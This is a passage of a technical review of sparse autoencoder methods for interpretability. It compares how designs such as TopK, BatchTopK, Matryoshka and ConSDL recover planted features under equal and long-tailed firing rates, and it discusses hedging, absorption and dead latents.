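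Another approach is to control how often latents fire. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each latent's offset during training until the latent fires at a target rate, and gives groups of latents different targets. Some latents remain available for rare features instead of all competing for common ones. This helps with assigning latents to features, which the fixed-activation theorem does not cover, but it does not increase the average gradient of a latent that fires rarely. Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that a simpler version of the method recovers all features when the data follow their statistical model.

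### Classical guarantees for unequal frequencies

Older dictionary-learning algorithms divide out the firing rate. They alternate between estimating the activations with the dictionary fixed and updating the dictionary with the activations fixed. In the Method of Optimal Directions, the dictionary update is a least-squares fit, which has the same form as D* in the theorem above. A natural-gradient step with matching moments moves part of the way to that fit. Online Dictionary Learning takes a single gradient step instead, but divides each direction's step by how much that direction is used in the data.

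Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, prove that both algorithms converge when the planted directions have unequal firing rates. They describe this as the first such theoretical result that does not assume the dictionary's directions are used about equally often. The proof assumes that every sample has the same number of active features, with random signs and bounded magnitudes, that no rate parameter exceeds 1/6, and that the planted directions overlap only slightly. The starting dictionary must also either be close to the planted one or have each of its directions clearly aligned with a different planted direction. Under these conditions, each iteration cuts the distance to the planted dictionary by at least a quarter until it reaches the target accuracy.

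The theorem sets no fixed minimum for the rarest feature's rate. Rarity instead raises the number of new samples that each iteration needs, roughly

N ≈ log m / (p_min³ ε²),

where ε is the target distance between a learned direction and its planted one. For SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features, with p_min = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 8 trillion samples per iteration, ignoring constants. Ruetz and Schnass call the formula too pessimistic and expect that log m/(p_min^1.5 ε) would suffice, which gives about 9 million. Making the rarest feature ten times rarer multiplies the proven requirement by 1,000 and the conjectured one by 32. Merely keeping its number of firings constant takes ten times as many samples.

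Neither figure is a forecast for an SAE. Most synthetic tests use positive magnitudes instead of random signs, and SynthSAEBench's highest rate of 0.4 exceeds the limit of 1/6. Ruetz and Schnass acknowledge that random starting directions are unlikely to meet the condition on the starting dictionary. They leave the case where most but not all directions converge for future work, but this is the usual outcome in an SAE test with a long tail.

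Frequency also affects how much overlap between directions an algorithm can handle when it is given the dictionary. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) shows that frequently used directions should overlap less with the others than rarely used ones do. Generators with random directions give common and rare features about the same overlap, so the common ones cause most of the interference.

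Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, allow features to fire in almost any pattern. They point out that a feature's direction cannot be recovered if the feature fires in very few samples. Their algorithm works if features fire uniformly at random in a small fraction of the samples, even when the rest follow an arbitrary pattern. The random samples in effect guarantee every feature a minimum firing rate.

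They also show that samples can identify the dictionary without that random fraction if every set of three features fires together at least occasionally. It is not always enough for every pair to fire together. Three independent features that each fire at a rate of 0.0005 fire together about once in 8 billion samples. SynthSAEBench's mutually exclusive siblings never fire together, so the benchmark cannot meet this condition with any number of samples, although an SAE may still recover its features by other means.

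## Equal against long-tailed rates in recovery experiments

Two groups have tested how unequal firing rates affect the number of planted features an SAE recovers by training the same SAE designs on data with equal and unequal rates. Korznikov and colleagues compared equal rates with log-uniform ones. Choi and colleagues used four Zipf exponents with each of four numbers of planted features. A long tail lowered recovery in most of these comparisons, but in the hardest ones it raised recovery and also changed which design performed best.

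### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues gave every SAE 3,200 latents, one for each planted feature, and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They planted 32 features per dimension because earlier synthetic tests had typically used about two, while SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension.

With equal rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three failing designs had an explained variance of about 0.67. With log-uniform rates, TopK fell to 43%, while the other three rose to between 7% and 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

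Both results would follow if each design learned only the features above its own frequency threshold. If an SAE recovers log-uniform features strictly from most to least common, TopK's 43% recovery puts its threshold at a rate of about 0.0009, and the other designs' 7% to 9% puts theirs at about 0.03. The equal rate of 0.00625 lies between these thresholds, so TopK would learn all the equally common features and the others would learn none, which is what happened. This is only an inference from the published totals. It fits Matryoshka less well, since Matryoshka recovered some features of middling frequency and missed some of the most common ones.

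Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to its hard limit on active latents, which allows fewer solutions that reconstruct well with the wrong directions, but they don't test this explanation. A better fit between a fixed count and the data can't explain the lead, because the number of active features varies across samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust its count to match.

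The geometry of this test is also unusually hard. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, use a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For k active features out of m, with known random directions, the number of dimensions needed is of the order of

k ln(m/k).

For 20 active features out of 3,200, this formula gives 101 dimensions, and the data have 100. For the settings of Choi and colleagues, it gives between 236 and 319, and their data have 768. The formula leaves out a constant, so these figures are useful only for comparison, but they suggest that Korznikov and colleagues worked close to the limit of what any method could decode. Near that limit, a small difference between two designs may determine whether an SAE recovers nearly all the features or almost none.

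### The same designs on SynthSAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues do not state how many samples they used in the synthetic runs. The 500 million tokens they report are for their language-model runs. The number of samples matters for the tail because the rarest log-uniform feature fires about three times in a million samples and about 1,600 times in 500 million. The same 43% could therefore reflect either a lack of examples or a failure to use them.

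Other training settings may matter too. The best evidence comes from SynthSAEBench, where different groups have trained the same designs on the same generator. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs there with 4,096 latents and 200 million samples, at target L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each. Matryoshka recovered directions best and had the highest F1, which peaked at about 0.88, despite its poor explained variance. Matching pursuit had the best explained variance but recovered features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. For every design, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

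Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. Their score is the mean cosine similarity between each feature and its best match. TopK scored highest, with 0.64 at a target L0 of 20 and 0.83 at 100. Matryoshka scored lowest, with 0.31 and 0.38.

Since both groups used the same generator, firing rates cannot explain why Matryoshka ranks first in one study and last in the other. Dictionary width and scoring may contribute, and training details probably do too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested portion of the Matryoshka dictionary its own auxiliary loss, which reduced the number of inactive latents. They also lowered the learning rate to zero over the last third of training. Similar changes greatly improved JumpReLU in the runs by Vafaii and colleagues described above.

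The near-total failure of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka in 100 dimensions is therefore weak evidence about those designs. TopK's fall from 99.9% to 43% is more informative because TopK clearly worked at equal rates. But without knowing the training length, we can't tell whether more samples would have closed the gap.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's lead an artifact of their simplified setup because, on real activations, a TopK SAE with frozen random components scored nearly as well as a fully trained one. But they also argue that those scores cannot detect whether an SAE has found the true features, so the scores are little evidence that TopK's advantage in finding them disappears. TopK also led in their runs on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and form a hierarchy.

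SynthSAEBench could be used to compare exponents, but its published test of firing rates varies sparsity without changing the shape of the tail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiplied all the rates by a common factor and scaled the SAEs' target L0 to match, so halving the rates lowered the target from 25 to 12.5. Matryoshka SAEs still led on recovery and matching pursuit SAEs on reconstruction. The order was similarly stable when they changed the correlations or deepened the hierarchy, but making magnitudes highly variable put the plain ReLU design first on direction recovery.

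### Four exponents and four dictionary sizes

Among these comparisons, only the one by Choi and colleagues varies the exponent in steps. They planted 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288 features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with one latent per feature. They trained each SAE for five passes over a million samples in batches of 128, or about 39,000 updates, and averaged each result over three runs. The standard deviation of direction recovery never exceeded 0.01.

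Two of the seven methods are new here. iSAE is a TopK variant that allows negative activations and penalises dictionaries in which different sparse codes give nearly the same reconstruction. ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues propose, has no encoder and solves for each sample's activations separately. The table gives direction recovery.

| Planted features | Exponent a | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit | iSAE | ConSDL |
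|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 6,144 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 6,144 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
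| 6,144 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 6,144 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 9,216 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 9,216 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
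| 12,288 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 12,288 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 12,288 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

Entries below 0.2 are close to the score of a random dictionary.

BatchTopK stays within 0.11 of TopK everywhere in this table, whereas in 100 dimensions one recovered nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. The smaller gap here is another reason not to treat the 100-dimension result as true of BatchTopK in general.

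### Why a tail can hurt or help

As the exponent rises, TopK gets steadily worse with 3,072 features, from 0.98 to 0.75, but steadily better with 12,288, from 0.18 to 0.36. The best exponent for TopK is 0 at the two smaller sizes, 0.7 at 9,216 features and 1.0 at 12,288.

Equal rates make every feature about equally hard to learn, so an SAE tends to learn nearly all of them or nearly none. As the number of features grows, TopK's recovery at equal rates drops from 0.98 to 0.81 and then to 0.23. With long-tailed rates at an exponent of 1.0, recovery declines more gradually, from 0.75 to 0.55, 0.45 and 0.36. The features then differ in difficulty, so when the problem gets harder, the SAE loses only the features it could barely learn before.

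In the easy setting, making some features more frequent helps little. At equal rates, each of the 3,072 features fires about 19,500 times in a million samples, which is evidently enough. Raising the exponent to 1.0 is therefore mostly a change for the worse, because it makes 357 features more common and the other 88% rarer, with the rarest firing only about 2,270 times.

In the hard setting, equal rates leave every feature unlearned, so long-tailed rates can hardly reduce recovery. With an exponent of 1.0, the long tail makes 1,230 of the 12,288 features fire more often than they would at equal rates, and these can still be learned.

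But the extra firings of the head do not explain the whole gain. If TopK had learned those 1,230 features perfectly and nothing else, its direction recovery would have been about 0.24. It was 0.36, so TopK must also have at least partly learned some features that fire less often than the equal-rate features it failed to learn.

A plausible reason is that features stop interfering once the SAE has learned them. At equal rates, about 60 features unknown to an untrained SAE are active in each sample, and none stands out enough for a latent to start learning it. With the steep tail, the SAE can learn the most common features first. Once it has learned the top 1,230, only about 14 unknown features are active in an average sample, which makes the rarer ones easier to detect. Choi and colleagues do not break recovery down by frequency, which would be the natural way to check this.

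Because the target L0 stays at 60, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of having more features from that of having rarer ones.

### How the exponent changes the ranking

Excluding ConSDL, the best method is always ReLU or matching pursuit at exponents of 0 and 0.5, and always TopK at 0.7 and 1.0, where it ties once with BatchTopK. With 6,144 features and equal rates, ReLU scores 0.97 and TopK 0.81, so a researcher who tested only equal rates would prefer ReLU. With the same number of features and an exponent of 1.0, ReLU scores 0.16 and TopK 0.55.

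Part of ReLU's collapse seems to be a training failure. At an exponent of 1.0, the ReLU SAEs had negative explained variance at all four sizes, between −0.07 and −0.38, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation. A ReLU SAE can predict the mean by switching off all its latents and using only its offset, which also makes its sparsity penalty zero. The trained SAEs were therefore far from minimising their loss. Steep tails may make that loss harder to minimise, but the low recovery scores don't show how well a well-trained ReLU SAE would do on such data.

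Matching pursuit's score falls even more abruptly. With 3,072 features, it is 0.99 at equal rates, 0.93 at an exponent of 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.7. Clipping begins to matter between exponents of 0.5 and 0.7, as the number of features that fire on every sample rises from zero to two. These always-on features can't be the whole cause, though, because matching pursuit also fails at an exponent of 0.5 with 9,216 features, none of which fire on every sample.

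Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have another explanation for matching pursuit's poor recovery. They suggest that its flexible selection of latents can use chance overlaps between planted directions to rebuild an activation without the right features. When they varied the number of dimensions on SynthSAEBench from 256 to 1,536, more overlap raised matching pursuit's explained variance but lowered its recovery. The equal-rate runs with 12,288 features fit this pattern. Matching pursuit and TopK both had a direction recovery of 0.18, but matching pursuit explained 0.57 of the variance and TopK only 0.40. The collapse at 0.7 with 3,072 features does not fit this pattern, because explained variance fell to 0.09 along with recovery.

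The failed matching-pursuit runs also converged on many of the same wrong directions. At that exponent, dictionaries from different training runs had a mean matched cosine of 0.60, although their match with the planted directions was only 0.25. Agreement between runs correlates strongly with recovery across the whole experiment, but relying on it here would be misleading. This is a reason for caution about matching pursuit on real models, where nobody can check the directions. Choi and colleagues measured an average agreement of 0.82 for matching pursuit on real models, close to ConSDL's 0.84.

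Matryoshka never beats TopK in this table, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best design for recovery on SynthSAEBench. The features in Choi and colleagues' data fire independently and have no hierarchy, so Matryoshka's general-to-specific ordering has no structure to match. The SynthSAEBench runs also used a dictionary with only a quarter as many latents as planted features. Either difference could reverse the ranking, even if firing rates had no effect.

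### How ConSDL works

ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning) keeps an SAE's decoder and replaces its encoder with a short optimisation for every sample. One training step has four parts:

1. With the dictionary D and offset v fixed, find non-negative activations z that minimise ½‖x − Dz − v‖² + λ Σ zⱼ. ConSDL uses FISTA, a standard iterative solver. It starts with all activations at zero, repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, subtracts a small constant and sets negative values to zero. The synthetic runs used 50 iterations.
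2. Keep the set of active latents and adjust their activations again without the penalty λ.
3. For each active latent, find the most similar other latent that is active on the same sample, and add a penalty if their cosine exceeds a margin.
4. Hold the activations fixed, take one gradient step on the dictionary and offset, and rescale every direction to unit length.

The solver in the first part lets overlapping latents compete to explain an activation, as they do in BeFOND.

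The second part corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes, which equals λ for an isolated feature. Choi and colleagues used λ between 0.15 and 0.5 with typical magnitudes near 1, so uncorrected activations would be 15% to 50% too low. The missing portion of every active feature would remain in the reconstruction error and add noise to the updates of all the other active latents.

ConSDL's lowest direction recovery is 0.92, with 12,288 features and an exponent of 1.0. In that setting, half of the features fire fewer than about 980 times in the million samples. An SAE that missed all of these would score at most about 0.58, so ConSDL must have learned most of the rare features. This means the samples contained enough information to learn them, and a shortage of examples can't be the main reason the other methods failed.

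The result is also relevant to the problem of slow gradients. Unlike BeFOND's update, ConSDL's does not divide out the firing rates, and the most common feature in this setting fires about 2,000 times as often as the rarest. The ordinary update was still fast enough with 39,000 steps and accurate activations.

Choi and colleagues call ConSDL's recovery near-perfect in all 16 settings. That is fair for the directions in most settings, but less so for the activations at an exponent of 1.0, where ConSDL had between 103 and 128 latents active on an average sample and the true L0 was about 50. At most one latent per active feature can be correct, so more than half of these activations must be false positives. They are probably weak, because coefficient recovery was still between 0.90 and 0.95. An F1 score counts weak and strong activations equally, so it would have shown much worse recovery.

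ConSDL is also slow to train. With 12,288 latents on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, it took about ten times as long per token as TopK, even with 30 solver iterations instead of 50. In the synthetic comparison, all methods train on the same number of samples, so with equal computing time the ordinary SAEs could have trained for at least ten times as many steps.

### Better inference or a better dictionary

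ConSDL's advantage could come from more accurate activations or from a more accurate dictionary. Choi and colleagues tested the first possibility by freezing the dictionaries of trained SAEs and solving for the activations again with FISTA. If a poor encoder were the only problem, this would fix coefficient recovery. The table shows the result for TopK at the four extremes of the experiment.

| Planted features | Exponent a | Direction recovery | Coefficient recovery, encoder | Coefficient recovery, solved again |
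|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| 3,072 | 1.0 | 0.755 | 0.578 | 0.649 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 12,288 | 1.0 | 0.356 | 0.141 | 0.144 |

Better inference helps very little unless the dictionary is good. In the difficult settings, the dictionary is the main limit on performance after training.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different test, which measured whether methods could recover features in new combinations. For example, the training data might combine feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data combine features 1 and 3. SAEs did badly, and running FISTA on their dictionaries did not fix this. In a control run, FISTA with the true dictionary gave near-perfect recovery at every size tried. The activations therefore contained the information, and the failure came from the learned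 directions. The experiments varied training-set size, number of features and sparsity, so they support the diagnosis in general but do not show that a long tail makes the problem worse.

However, testing a frozen dictionary only shows what is wrong at the end of training. Inaccurate activations push the dictionary towards the wrong target, so bad inference during training could cause a bad dictionary that good inference afterwards cannot repair.

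Accurate inference during training does not seem to be enough for recovery. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested DL-FISTA, a classical dictionary learning method that uses FISTA to solve for each sample's activations throughout training. It learned better dictionaries than SAEs on small problems, but it too failed when the number of features grew large. Choi and colleagues could not get stable results from DL-FISTA in their settings and left it out of their comparison.

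The main additions in ConSDL are the second adjustment of the activations and the penalty on similar latents. Choi and colleagues removed each in turn, but only on real activations, where they had to use agreement between training runs as the score. On Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents, adding the second adjustment to plain sparse coding raised agreement from 0.29 to 0.84. On CLIP, an image model, the same change made almost no difference (0.84 against 0.85). Adding the similarity penalty to the second adjustment slightly lowered agreement on both models, though it removed thousands of nearly identical latents that had inflated the score.

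ConSDL probably succeeds because accurate activations during training lead to a better dictionary, and correcting the shrinkage keeps this process stable at larger sizes. The ablation of BeFOND supports a similar explanation, since competition between overlapping latents accounted for much of its recovery. Confirming the explanation for long tails would require repeating the ablation of ConSDL on synthetic data at several exponents. It would also be useful to train an ordinary encoder to imitate the solver's activations while ConSDL updates the dictionary. If the encoder then matched the solver on test data, its usual inaccuracy would be due to joint training and not a limit on what an encoder can compute.

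### What else changes with the exponent

Choi and colleagues kept the pool at a million samples for every setting, so a steeper exponent leaves fewer distinct examples of the rarest features. ConSDL's success shows that these examples were sufficient in principle, but a less efficient method might need more. Training the SAEs on fresh samples throughout would be an easy way to test whether they do. Longer training would also help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their SAEs on 200 million samples, 40 times as many as the five million presentations here.

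Because of clipping, the steepest setting differs from the others in more than its exponent. Its lower L0 should make recovery easier because fewer features interfere, but its always-on features add a large constant that the SAE has to absorb, which should make recovery harder. The net effect is unknown. Moving from equal rates to an exponent of 0.5 involves no clipping, and over that step TopK loses 0.04 with 3,072 features and gains 0.12 with 12,288. The reversal described above therefore does not depend on clipping.

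The number of active latents also changes between settings. For TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and iSAE, Choi and colleagues tried targets of 60, 90 and 120 and reported the best result in each setting. With 3,072 features, the best target for TopK was 60 at equal rates, 90 at the two middle exponents and 60 at an exponent of 1.0. The drop from 0.98 to 0.75 is therefore between the best of three runs at each end, and an SAE with one fixed target could show a larger drop. At the steepest exponent, even a target of 60 made TopK activate at least nine surplus latents on an average sample.

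Matching pursuit always ran for 60 iterations, with no such choice available. This puts it at some disadvantage against TopK, though probably not enough to explain a gap of 0.89 to 0.25. For ReLU and ConSDL, the penalty was chosen in each setting to give comparable sparsity, but ReLU's measured L0 still ranged from 56 to 126.

Choi and colleagues draw magnitudes from the same distribution for every feature, so magnitude is not a confound as it is in the small Zipf experiment of O'Neill and colleagues, where rare features are also weak.

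## Telling apart missed, merged, duplicate, dead and dense latents

A low recovery score can mean that an SAE has no latent for a feature, one latent for two features, or two latents for one feature. These faults have different causes and remedies. Two tables are usually enough to tell them apart. The matching table lists the cosine between every planted direction and every latent. The firing table records how often each planted feature and each latent fires, alone and together.

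| Fault | Matching table | Firing counts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed feature | No latent above chance for that feature | No latent fires mainly with it |
| Merged features | One latent at about 0.7 to 0.8 with each of two features | The latent fires as often as both features combined |
| Duplicate latents | Several latents close to the same direction | They fire together, or divide one feature's firings between them |
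| Dead latent | Usually at chance for every feature | No firings in a long enough window |
| Dense latent, correct | Close to 1 with one common feature | Same rate as that feature |
| Dense latent, mixed | Low cosines with many features | Fires far more often than any feature it resembles |

### When one latent covers two rare features

Suppose an SAE has only one latent left for two planted features. Both have rate p and magnitude 1, they never fire together, and the cosine between them is c. If the latent has unit direction d and its activation is the projection of the sample onto d, it removes on average

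p [(d · f₁)² + (d · f₂)²]

from the squared error. A latent along f₁ removes p(1 + c²), because it also picks up a little of f₂. A latent halfway between the features has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each and removes p(1 + c). For any c between 0 and 1, the halfway direction removes more.

The rate p multiplies both results, so it is overlap between the features that forces merging, not rarity alone. If the features are perpendicular, a shared latent and a dedicated one remove the same amount of error. In SynthSAEBench, where a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15, the shared latent would remove 1.15p, the dedicated one 1.02p, and two separate latents 2p. Adding a second latent therefore lowers the error by a further 0.85p, which is worth having unless a more common feature still lacks a latent.

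A sparsity penalty discourages merging. Under an L1 penalty with weight λ, a projection of size s lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)² instead of s², and this shrinks the combined reduction from two weak activations more than the reduction from one strong one. With λ = 0.2, sharing a latent gives the lower loss only if the cosine similarity c between the two features exceeds about 0.085. Many pairs still meet this condition, since among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, each has more than 100 neighbours with a cosine similarity above that threshold.

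Unequal rates can make the SAE miss the rarer feature instead of merging the two. If one feature is ten times as common as the other and c is 0.15, the best direction for a single latent lies less than one degree from the common feature. Long-tailed rates should therefore produce misses where a tail feature competes with a head feature, and mergers within the tail, where many features are about equally rare. Under a Zipf law with an exponent of 1 or less, the rarest half of the features have rates within a factor of two of each other, and they almost never fire together if they are independent.

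A merged latent at c = 0.15 has a cosine of 0.76 with each feature. It can catch nearly every firing of both, but its precision for either one is about 0.5. In 100 dimensions, where close neighbours overlap more, both features can pass a cosine threshold of 0.8, and only the low precision then shows that the latent is merged. Korznikov and colleagues plot each feature's best cosine against its frequency, which does not show whether matched features share a latent.

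The remedy for a missed feature depends on whether training did not find a better solution or the current solution gives a lower loss. An experimenter can test this by setting one latent to the missing planted direction, with an encoder that responds to it, and continuing the training. If the latent keeps that direction, the original training had not found the feature, and longer training or a better optimiser may help. If it drifts away, using the latent for something else gives a lower loss, and the SAE needs more latents or a different loss.

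### Features that fire together

Perpendicular features can also mix if their firings are correlated. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Feature Hedging* with two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 fired on 25% of samples, and they varied how often feature 2 fired when feature 1 was on and when it was off.

| Relation | Feature 2's rate, feature 1 on | Feature 2's rate, feature 1 off | What the latent learned |
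|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 alone |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | The same, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

This mixing is called feature hedging. It results from minimizing reconstruction error, because reconstructing part of an untracked feature gives a lower error than leaving it out. A higher L1 penalty did not reduce hedging in the hierarchical case, since feature 2 fires only when the latent is already active.

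The amount of mixing follows from the same kind of calculation as before. If encoder and decoder share one direction and the offset is free, the squared error is lowest along the direction of greatest variance. For two perpendicular features, that direction tilts from feature 1 towards feature 2 by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2 × covariance / (variance of feature 1 − variance of feature 2).

In the hierarchical case, the covariance is 0.0375 and the variances are 0.1875 and 0.0475. The tilt is 14 degrees, so the latent's cosine with feature 2 is a quarter of its cosine with feature 1. Chanin and colleagues measured a ratio of about a quarter.

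When parent and child are both rare, the tilt depends almost entirely on the ratio of their rates. A child that fires a fifth as often as its parent mixes in at 24%, and one that fires a hundredth as often mixes in at 1%. A steep drop in rate from parent to child therefore leads to a clean miss, while a gentle drop leads to hedging.

Hedging is easy to overlook in the matching table. Suppose a rare parent feature has four mutually exclusive children, each active on a fifth of the parent's firings, and a single latent represents all five features. The latent's best direction has a cosine of 0.92 with the parent, so the parent counts as recovered, and 0.19 with each child. In 768 dimensions, a child's best match among thousands of latents would have a cosine not much below 0.19 by chance. But 0.19 is far above chance for one particular latent, so an experimenter who looks up the parent's latent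 in each child's row will see the mixing clearly.

With two latents instead of one, the SAEs learned the correlated features correctly. Hierarchical features then lead to a different fault, absorption, in which the parent's latent stops firing whenever the child's latent fires. The child's latent takes over the parent's contribution, so its direction is the sum of the two features, with a cosine of about 0.71 to each if their magnitudes are equal. This looks like a merger, except that the parent also has its own nearly perfect latent, whose recall falls by exactly the child's share of the parent's firings.

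Language models have no planted directions to check latents against, so Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and trained them further. If the old latents had absorbed parts of untracked features, the new ones should draw those parts out. They measured how much further the old latents moved along the new latents' directions than along random ones. As a control, they trained a copy without new latents on the same text. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages drew most from an old latent for the HTML attribute that links to them.

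Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs absorb less but hedge more, because their inner portions act as narrow SAEs. To balance the two, Chanin and colleagues gave each nested portion's loss its own weight. In a test with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner portion made the two distortions nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2b, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each step inwards improved several benchmark scores over both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. But a single weight per portion cannot suit every feature, because the amount of hedging depends on each feature pair's rates.

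### Dead latents under a steep Zipf law

Choi and colleagues count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one sample in a million. When the planted features fired at equal rates, their SAEs had no dead latents, apart from 440 in the smallest iSAE. At a Zipf exponent of 1.0, every method had some dead latents. The table shows means over three runs for SAEs with one latent per planted feature.

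| Latents | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | ReLU | Matching pursuit | iSAE | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 22 | 5 | 139 | 275 | 4 | 1,035 | 13 |
| 6,144 | 200 | 62 | 202 | 135 | 11 | 3,994 | 23 |
| 9,216 | 573 | 1 | 7 | 68 | 10 | 7,082 | 83 |
| 12,288 | 1,723 | 1,002 | 541 | 198 | 4 | 10,167 | 154 |

For TopK, the share of dead latents rises from under 1% to 14% as the dictionary grows. It is zero for every dictionary size at an exponent of 0.7, so dead latents appear quite suddenly between 0.7 and 1.0. The counts for BatchTopK and Matryoshka vary irregularly, perhaps because Choi and colleagues picked the best of three sparsity targets separately in each setting.

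Poor recovery comes mostly from latents that fire but point in the wrong direction, and dead latents account for only a small part of it. In the largest TopK SAE, direction recovery was 0.36, and replacing all 1,723 dead latents with perfect ones would raise it by about 0.12.

A dictionary with no dead latents can have worse recovery than one with many. With 12,288 latents and equal rates, every iSAE latent was alive, but direction recovery was 0.16, the level of a random dictionary. At an exponent of 1.0, 83% of the latents were dead, but recovery was 0.26. If the dead latents score at chance, the 2,121 living ones must average about 0.74, which is fairly good, although iSAE's coefficient recovery stayed at 0.02. A plausible explanation is that with equal rates, every latent responds to some mixture of unlearned features, whereas with a steep tail, a minority of latents learn the most frequent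 features and then usually outcompete the others to be active.

### How long to watch a silent latent

A latent that correctly tracks a very rare feature can look dead if the evaluation window is too short. If the feature occurs at a rate of p per sample, the probability that the latent never fires in N samples is about e^(−pN). The rarest log-uniform feature of Korznikov and colleagues has a rate of 10^(−5.5), so pN is 0.316 in a window of 100,000 samples, and a perfect latent for that feature would have a 73% chance of never firing.

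The error also inflates the count of dead latents across a whole dictionary. If feature frequencies are drawn from the log-uniform distribution, a perfect SAE with one latent for each of the 3,200 planted features would appear to have, on average, about 280 dead latents after 100,000 samples and about three after a million. Keeping the chance of this error below 1% for every feature requires a window of about 4.6/p samples, where p is the lowest feature frequency, or 1.5 million samples here.

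The counts in the table do not have this problem, because even the rarest feature in those experiments fires about 489 times per million samples. A latent that fires less than once per million therefore cannot be tracking any planted feature correctly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the reverse case on SynthSAEBench. At a low target L0, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had many latents that counted as dead over a million samples. These latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to register in that window. Even the benchmark's rarest features fire hundreds of times per million samples, so the latents were not tracking rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

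If the generator contains features too rare to appear reliably in any practical window, the matching table can help distinguish dead latents from latents that represent those features. A silent latent is dead if its cosine similarity with every planted direction is at chance level. If a silent latent instead has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a rare feature, the experimenter can generate extra samples with that feature switched on and see whether the latent fires.

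### Auxiliary losses

A latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so ordinary training cannot revive it. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a task of their own:

1. Reconstruct the activation x with the living latents and compute the error e = x − x̂.
2. Take the dead latents that respond most strongly to the sample, usually up to half as many as the activation has dimensions (384 of them for d = 768).
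3. Reconstruct e from these latents alone, and add the squared error of that reconstruction to the loss.
4. Scale the added term down when fewer latents are dead than step 2 allows.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how Matryoshka SAEs train dead latents. The standard version trains every dead latent on the error of the full dictionary. But a dead latent among the first 128 has to help those 128 latents rebuild the activation without the rest of the dictionary, and their error is much larger. The new version trains the dead latents added by each nested portion on that portion's own error. It produced fewer dead latents and better SAEs, most noticeably at a low L0, but did not eliminate dead latents.

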